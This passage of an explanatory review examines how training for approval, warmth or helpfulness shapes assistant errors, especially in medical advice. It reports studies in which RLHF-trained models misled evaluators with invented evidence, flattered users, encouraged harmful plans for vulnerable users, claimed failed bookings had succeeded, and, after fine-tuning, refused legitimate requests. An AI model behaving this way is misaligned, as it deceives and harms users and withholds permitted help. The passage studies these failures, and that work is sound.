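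The bias also appeared where self-interest conflicted with the common good. As 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, reversing the question produced a gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

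Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. This is better evidence about training than the referral studies, because all three versions started from the same pretraining. However, it covers only one model family, and fine-tuning for chat combines imitation of curated examples with training on preferences. The bias could have come from either, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for harmlessness.

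*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if asked to, and in the other the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that declines to intervene in both versions leaves the deer alive in the first and dead in the second, so it is following the default rather than any view about the deer. The eight models tested did this in 6% to 55% of dilemmas, and in three model families the larger model did it less. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but showed the opposite bias 23% of the time, intervening in both versions. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to expose the problem, and did not test when in training it arises.

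In their test, declining to intervene always meant answering "no", so a preference for that word would look like a preference for inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separately varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models instead favoured one verdict, a bias that the usual reversed question did not reveal. When the models answered in free text, their decisions largely agreed with a graded measure of their views. People usually receive advice as free text, so yes-or-no tests may overstate how often a "no" bias affects them.

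Omission bias also differs from caution about danger. For the man with chest pain, doing nothing means staying at home, so a model biased towards inaction would reassure him, while a model biased towards referral would send him to hospital. Training could produce both biases, so calling a model "too cautious" would not predict which advice he would get.

### Two pressures in one model

The same assistant could be too cautious or not cautious enough depending on how a question is worded, so evidence of excessive caution does not refute the claim about agreement. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful-looking text in the documents a model retrieves can make it refuse a harmless question. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for a similar problem with medically safe questions that contain words such as "kill" or "overdose".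 A user who plays down the danger could instead make the model less cautious.

If this view is right, an assistant will tend to be cautious when the topic looks dangerous and to agree when the asker plays down the danger. It would tend to send the man to hospital if he wrote that he had "crushing" pain, even if the rest of his message pointed to a pulled muscle. If he wrote that it was "just indigestion again", the assistant would tend to agree, even if he also mentioned his arm.

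In signal detection terms, the wording of each message moves the line. Suppose alarming words put the line at 0 for half of the 1,000 people, dismissive words put it at 2 for the other half, and the wording is unrelated to the real danger. The assistant would miss 26 emergencies and raise 235 false alarms, compared with 16 and 143 if the line stayed at 1. Its measured d′ across all the messages would fall from 2 to about 1.3, even though it could judge the symptoms as well as before.

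Such a model would often make both kinds of error, as ChatGPT Health did. But a model that was simply bad at judging urgency could produce the same error totals, so the totals can't distinguish between the two. A better test would hold the symptoms fixed and vary the alarming words and the asker's guess separately. *Sense and Sensitivity* varied the tone of its rewritten cases but not the asker's own diagnosis. Evidence that the asker's guess affects the advice is weaker in medicine. In the ChatGPT Health test, reassurance from family or friends did not consistently make the advice less urgent.

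But people often use both kinds of wording at once, as in "it's a crushing pain, but I'm sure it's only indigestion". The two-pressure view doesn't predict which cue will affect the response more, and that may depend on how heavily a developer weighted harmlessness against approval.

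## Whether changing the training changes the errors

The most direct way to test whether training causes these errors is to train two copies of one model with different rewards and compare their mistakes. Both copies learned the same facts in pretraining and receive the same messages, so missing knowledge and incomplete questions can't explain a difference between them. Several teams have run experiments close to this design, mostly with small models and simulated users. Another team used no rewards and instead changed the style of the examples that models imitate.

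### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five assistants, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, to sound friendlier. They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies with more empathy, informality and validation while keeping the meaning and facts the same. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no raters or reward model, so the experiment tests the effect of training on warmer examples, not of rewarding models for approval.

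The test questions covered medical exams, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and trivia. Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, or about 7.4 points on average. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and message, since the averages on plain questions are lower.

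Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the assistant, or the stakes. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Mentioning the stakes left the gap at 7.4 points, although that figure combines high and low stakes.

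When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message was also emotional. On questions with neither, it was 6.8 points higher. The increase was therefore largest for users who were both upset and mistaken, but sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the increase remained when there was no false belief to agree with.

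To check whether any further training would make the models worse, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warm training from 7.4 percentage points to 7.0.

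The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong. The stable scores also suggest that most of the models retained their knowledge and that the training changed how they used it in conversation.

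The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. GPT-4o could have softened some corrections while rewriting them, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If that happened often, the models learned softer corrections from the examples. But a system prompt asking for warmth, without any training, had a similar effect, though it was weaker and less consistent. It lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy by up to 12 points when users stated a false belief. The models had apparently linked warmth with yielding to users before the experiment began. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link could come from human conversation, where people soften hard truths to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

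Raters of personal advice seemed to reward a sympathetic manner but not acceptance of the asker's story. If warmth causes errors, rewarding the manner alone could still make the advice worse. Nobody has yet shown this using a reward, and Ibrahim and colleagues used only examples and instructions.

### Rewarding answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, changed the reward. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. One version of the reward came from votes in Chatbot Arena, and another from people's judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a coding model of the same size and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because human evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple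 tests.

People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument, and ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes for each program. The training barely improved correctness, but it made people more likely to approve:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
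|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions didn't become harder to judge. Readers already struggled before the training, misjudging about 42% of the arguments, when random guessing would have misjudged half. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, they misjudged 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

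The evaluators' written comments help explain why. After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. Before training, its arguments sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The coding model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some badly broken programs passed every test they tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

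Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for being correct. People judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. On the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. This is close to the ideal test because the researchers kept the starting model and tasks the same and changed the reward. The result supports the claim that rewarding a model for looking right makes its errors harder to notice.

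The study doesn't show that such a reward makes errors more frequent, since accuracy hardly changed. It also provides no evidence about guessing, because the reading model had to pick one of two answers and could not abstain. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. But someone who asks an assistant about a tight chest, like the people in the study, has no answer key, and may spend less than three minutes on the reply.

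### Rewarding a thumbs-up

Wen and colleagues' model had no information about the people who would judge its answers, but a model trained on feedback from its own users can pick up clues about them from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the assistant on that feedback over repeated rounds.

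In one setting, users in therapy-style conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. In another, they asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The assistant behaved well in both at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful plans and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after this training.

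Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of meeting none of the vulnerable 2%.

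The training often barely changed scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and it did not change them at all when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Another remedy used a second model to discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of travelling, which also let it avoid reporting the booking error.

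The experiment's weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers told them what to reward, and some descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. In another setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users try something harmful, enjoy it and rate the assistant more highly. The study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how much real feedback resembles it. If some does, errors could be predictable for a particular kind of user but barely show in an average across all users.

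### Rewarding advice before the outcome is known

Users often rate advice before they know whether it was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing matters by training Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution but have to ask the assistant because the specifications were hidden. A larger Llama model played the shopper and compared the service it received, in one version immediately after the conversation and in the other after learning how the purchase had turned out.

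The researchers then had 200 people shop with one or other of the resulting 8-billion-parameter assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

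Buying nothing scored 0 for value, an unsuitable product scored −1, and a suitable one scored up to 1 depending on its price. The people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would therefore have done better, on average, to buy nothing. When the conversation ended, they were just as pleased with it as users of the other version were with theirs, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the other version.

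In a follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked at what the assistants trained on immediate ratings told shoppers. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. Its specifications showed that it had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it lacked it, or left the feature out. They compared the assistant's claims before and after RLHF:

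| What the specifications showed | Claimed it had the feature, before | Claimed it had the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

When the specifications didn't mention the feature, the assistant usually admitted before training that it lacked the information. After training, it almost always gave a definite answer, even though it had no more information than before. The missing information made an error possible in both versions, but the reward largely determined whether the assistant made one.

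The training also skewed the errors toward claiming that the feature was present. With no information about the feature, the original assistant said it was present 20.9% of the time and absent 16.8% of the time, so its unsupported claims were nearly balanced. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 5.8%. Someone who knew that shoppers would rate the conversation before opening the box could have predicted this skew.

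These results roughly fit the mathematics of the reward gap. If false optimism earned the same extra reward whether the feature was absent or not mentioned, ideal training would multiply its odds by the same factor in both cases. The odds rose about 21-fold when the specifications did not mention the feature and about 16-fold when they showed it was absent. The rise in percentage points was larger where the assistant had been less sure, as the theory predicts.

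Liang and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They then compared these beliefs with its claims to shoppers:

index = 1 − |r|, where r = [(mean p when it claims "true" − mean p when it claims "false") / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

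Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true". The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because a liar's claims still depend on what the liar believes.

Suppose the assistant's beliefs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35. If it claims "true" half the time, with an average belief of 0.8 for those claims and 0.2 for the others, the index is about 0.14. If it claims "true" 90% of the time, with average beliefs of 0.52 and 0.32, the index rises to about 0.83, although the overall mean and spread of its beliefs are the same. In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285. This suggests that the assistant's claims followed its own estimates less closely after RLHF, provided that multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of what a model believes.

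Another model labelled the replies for misleading language, such as paltering (saying something true to create a false impression). It found more of every type after training. People who applied the same labels barely agreed with one another, so the counts of false claims are stronger evidence. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, at about 8–10% across 100 other assistant roles, compared with 27–58% among the shoppers the model had trained on.

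Both papers used small models and simulated raters, although real people did the shopping in the final test. A shopper quickly discovers whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who takes advice to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was right, so a developer would find it much harder to collect ratings after the outcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and cited risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

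OpenAI had published a shorter explanation a few days earlier. A passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, says that OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. The passage also says that for this update OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Williams and colleagues had warned about using this kind of feedback as a reward five months earlier, and the model erred in the direction they would have predicted.

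Unlike a simulation, the case shows that the problem can reach the public despite a large company's checks. It is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are, because an update can change several things at once. A controlled test would need a second version of the update that differed only in how much weight user feedback received. Willison (2025), a blogger, quotes OpenAI's description of its process, which includes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses as well as feedback, so new examples could also have contributed to the flattery.

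OpenAI's fix doesn't isolate the cause either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its core training techniques, change its system prompts and build more guardrails. If later versions flattered people less, any of these changes could have been responsible. The diagnosis also comes from the company that made the mistake. OpenAI knows far more than outsiders about what it changed, but outsiders can't rerun the training to check its account.

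### Are more accurate models readier to abstain?

Comparing successive models is an even looser test, because companies change the data, model size and rewards together. A new model's better sycophancy score would be hard to interpret, because the standard tests detected so little in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Abstention is easier to compare, because a tester can count how often a model answers a factual question incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

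AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, separates guessing from ignorance with a measure it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

A model that knows little but admits it has a low rate. One that knows a great deal and guesses at everything else has a rate of 100%. The same calculation works for the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026, with and without their safeguard of abstaining when two answers disagreed:

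| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Rate with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 30% |

Rounding could shift these rates by a few points, but the more accurate models clearly weren't more likely to abstain when they lacked the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and almost never abstained in those cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 was the least accurate and abstained in about half of them. With the safeguard, all four rates fell to between 23% and 30% without any retraining or new facts.

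Four models from four companies aren't enough to establish a trend over time. OpenAI's figures for two of its smaller models are better evidence of one. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate fell from about 99% for o4-mini to 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, with little change in accuracy. This suggests that developers can make a model more likely to abstain without increasing its knowledge. It isn't clear from these figures which part of the training made the difference.

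The rate also depends on instructions. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from about 25% to 98% when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty. A published figure therefore describes a model under one set of instructions, and someone who asks for a straight answer may get much more reckless advice than that figure suggests.

A model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily give fewer wrong answers overall. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were wrong about equally often, so a person with a typical question ran about the same risk with either. They differed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. If neither could work out whether the woman's painkiller was safe with her tablets, and they behaved as they did on SimpleQA, Gemini would almost certainly give her a wrong answer, while about half the time Claude would tell her that it didn't know.

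## Medical advice: which way the errors lean

Medicine offers the most evidence about which way the errors lean, because doctors can often agree beforehand on what a patient should do. The best clue to an error's cause is what triggers it. If training for approval causes the errors, we would expect a man with chest pain to get different advice depending on whether he hopes to stay at home or wants to go to hospital.

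### Patients who resist a referral

Ratneswaran and colleagues ran a test of this kind on sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep, and presented it at the European Respiratory Society's congress in September 2026. According to epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026), they wrote seven fictional cases that met the guidelines for referral to a sleep study, then ran 700 scripted conversations about them with the five most widely used free chatbots. In half of the conversations, the simulated patient cooperated. In the other half, the patient had the same medical facts but played down the symptoms and resisted referral.

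The chatbots recommended a specialist assessment in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients. When patients were reluctant, the chatbots still recommended it in 64.3% of conversations, ranging from 55.7% for the worst chatbot to 85.7% for the best. The trade magazine RT reports much lower figures for the most serious cases, 22% for textbook severe cases and 32% for patients who fell asleep while driving. When the chatbots left out the referral in driving cases, they usually didn't mention the danger of driving either.

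Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the chatbots gave the right advice every time a cooperative patient supplied the same facts. The result also fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the released versions of open models gave in to objections far more often than the pretrained versions. That suggests post-training is the cause, but it doesn't show that raters' approval in particular is responsible.

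The direction of the errors is less informative than what triggered them. No chatbot overstated the risk, but every patient in the study needed a referral and the reluctant ones all wanted to avoid it, so agreeing with them could only lead to too little care. A fuller test would include healthy people who demand a sleep study. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes, as a clinical argument rather than a measured result, how agreement could instead harm a frightened patient. If someone with an irrational fear asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a sycophantic model may list unlikely ways it could happen and so strengthen the fear.

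The results for severe cases fit the mathematics of the reward gap poorly, because the chatbots gave way most often when the need for referral was clearest, rather than when it was most uncertain. Perhaps the scripted patients pushed harder in severe cases because they had more to play down. The figures may also rest on very few scripts. If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each case accounts for only 50 of the conversations with reluctant patients. They tested only chatbots, so we don't know how often a doctor would give way to the same patients.

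### Requests that rest on a false claim

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with a false claim that they could recognise. The researchers told each model to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen, so neither can be safer than the other. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names with generic names almost perfectly. The researchers repeated the request for 50 drugs, some common in training text and others rare.

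They then added two hints to the request. One allowed the model to refuse, and the other told it to first recall how the two names were related.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | at least 66% |

Permission to refuse alone raised refusals to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o, but it barely affected the Llama models. Permission adds no information about drugs, so a lack of drug knowledge can't explain why the two GPT models complied without it. Llama 3 8B, however, mostly refused without explaining what was wrong with the request when given both hints, so it may have responded to the permission without detecting the flaw.

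Chen and colleagues attribute the models' compliance to training for helpfulness, but they did not compare models trained with different rewards. Any training to follow instructions could produce the same compliance, and a request for a persuasive letter puts more pressure on a model to comply than a question does. The models they tested are also old. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which training models for warmth raised their error rates on medical questions, is better evidence of the effect of training itself.

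The errors had no fixed direction. The letters raised a false alarm about one name and gave false reassurance about the other, and the results were similar when the researchers swapped the names. Predicting which name the model would warn against required reading the request, not just knowing that the model was sycophantic.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 example answers to such requests, written by larger models with the help of both hints. They tested the models on 100 false requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of cases, and Llama in 70%. The training also carried over to other pairs of names, such as writers and their pseudonyms, and scores on ten standard tests barely changed.

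The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. Of 20 such requests, including some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained each refusal. But refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests suggests that the models improved partly by becoming more likely to refuse in general, as well as by getting better at spotting false claims. They might therefore refuse to help someone pass on a genuine safety warning.

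### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. This widely reported figure is weak evidence that the tool was trained to reassure, because the errors were confined to two conditions. Of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned a single asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers separately tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these conditions.

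The misses therefore occurred in emergencies that were still developing. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A model that is bad at predicting how an illness will progress would make this mistake even if nobody had rewarded it for agreeing. One of the journal's reviewers suggested that the missed emergencies and the tendency towards middling urgency probably reflected the distribution of the training data. Neither explanation has direct support, since Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only the finished product.

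Here are the errors in all 480 answers to cases with a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct advice | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 51.6% | not possible |
| All cases | 9.0% | 24.8% |

In the two middle rows, where the model could err either way, 36 of its 46 errors overstated urgency and ten understated it. That agrees with Kopka and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's models tend to overstate urgency. This tendency doesn't make the tool safe, because undertriage can do more harm in total even if it happens less often. Across all cases, there were about 2.8 false alarms for every case of undertriage, so undertriage did more total harm if it was, on average, more than 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

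ChatGPT Health also became more cautious when it had less information. For people who could safely stay at home, it gave overly urgent advice 34% of the time when the message included test results and examination findings, and 95% when it didn't. Scoring answers for accuracy should favour reassurance about unexplained symptoms, so something in this product had the opposite effect.

In cases that clearly needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, reassurance from friends or family made no clear difference to how often the advice wasn't urgent enough (17.9% of answers without it, 13.4% with it). In borderline cases, the odds ratio for a shift in advice was 11.7, and a small majority of the shifts were towards less urgent care. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports this ratio as a marked shift towards less urgent care, but the ratio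 doesn't measure the direction of the shifts.

When a patient had thought of a method of suicide, ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 answers if the case included no test results, but in none if it included laboratory values and vital signs. The error was systematic, and a tester could trigger it at will. It fits neither a tendency to please, since the patient's wishes were the same in both versions, nor missing medical facts.

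### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original prompt and three variations on it, which changed the wording, the answer format or both. In each row, the figure is the share of answers to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that counted as not urgent enough:

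| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% |

The 17% is lower than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the researchers used only one of the 16 versions of each case. ChatGPT Health missed one in four emergencies on those versions.

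The answers behind the 50% are less alarming than the figure itself. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Two AI judges, who had to assign each reply one of the four levels, scored this as "within 24–48 hours". Three-fifths of all free-text replies in the patient's style made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and over a third asked a question.

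Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate version of the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose the correct letter in four of 25 attempts and recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

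Across all 60 cases, the judges counted 170 free-text verdicts as too urgent and 137 as not urgent enough. When a case included test results, 76 verdicts were too urgent and 34 were not urgent enough. With symptoms alone, 94 were too urgent and 103 were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health had been more cautious when it had less information, but here the lean towards caution mostly disappeared without test results.

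Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also relied on one physician to check the scoring. That physician doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, so some of the 28 misses in that scenario may reflect disagreement between doctors rather than errors by the model.

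A conditional reply to the man with chest pain, such as "go to hospital if the pain spreads to your arm", could be good advice if he checks for this and acts on it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use correct suggestions, so the reply may protect him less than a physician reading it would expect.

### Omissions and harmful actions

Advice can also do harm by leaving something out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this with 100 cases based on written questions that doctors sent to specialists. For each case, they listed dozens of things a doctor might do, and three physicians rated every option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher, which could be a blood test, counted as a harmful omission. Recommending one rated 3 or lower, which could be a needless trip to the emergency department for a simple urinary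 infection, counted as a harmful action.

The researchers tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the worst system's advice was safer.

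Most omissions leave the patient with less care than they need, so this looks like a lean towards too little caution. *IatroBench* (2026) likewise found that omissions caused more harm than harmful actions did in six models. But models may give incomplete advice because they lack skill, not because they are trying to please. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that weaker models' severe errors were more often omissions. All the models also did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that shouldn't have affected the advice.

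General-purpose models did better when the researchers asked them for a complete plan, so a lack of knowledge evidently doesn't explain all their omissions. Post-training may have made them stop too early, but the researchers didn't test this. The automated grader was also strict, often counting a step as omitted when the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up.

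One of the example cases does suggest deference. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a cautious second attempt and cited her wishes as one reason. A good doctor would weigh those wishes too. Testing whether they changed the advice would require a second version of the case in which she had no preference.

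### AI as a check on clinicians

The strongest contrary evidence comes from studies in which clinicians made fewer mistakes with AI than without it. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two using anything they liked. The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. Doctors were not trained with a reward model, yet they omit things too, which is another reason not to treat omissions as a sign of training for approval.

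*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Across 39,849 visits, it compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety risk that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

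Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When the clinics later called patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the tool also prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their records. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

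The study didn't measure which way the remaining errors leaned, so it doesn't refute the claim about training. It does count against the idea that GPT-4o's training made its medical advice unreliable in every setting. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for letters arguing for a false claim, it wrote every one. But when Penda asked it to look for mistakes in Nairobi, it was, if anything, too critical at first. It gave so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that Penda had to make GPT-4o's instructions more lenient.

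Models are still prone to error when the clinician's own reasoning is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a test in which 21 models read a clinician's mistaken reasoning about a case and then proposed next steps. The models often repeated the clinician's harmful suggestions. Fewer harmful steps remained when the researchers kept only those that appeared in most of a model's answers to the same case. In ten of the models, this removed every step copied from the clinician that could have led to a patient's death, because those errors varied from one answer to the next. In the other 11, at least one potentially fatal step appeared in most of the answers, so a clinician who asked again would probably have seen it again.

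## Personal, legal and security advice: which way the errors lean

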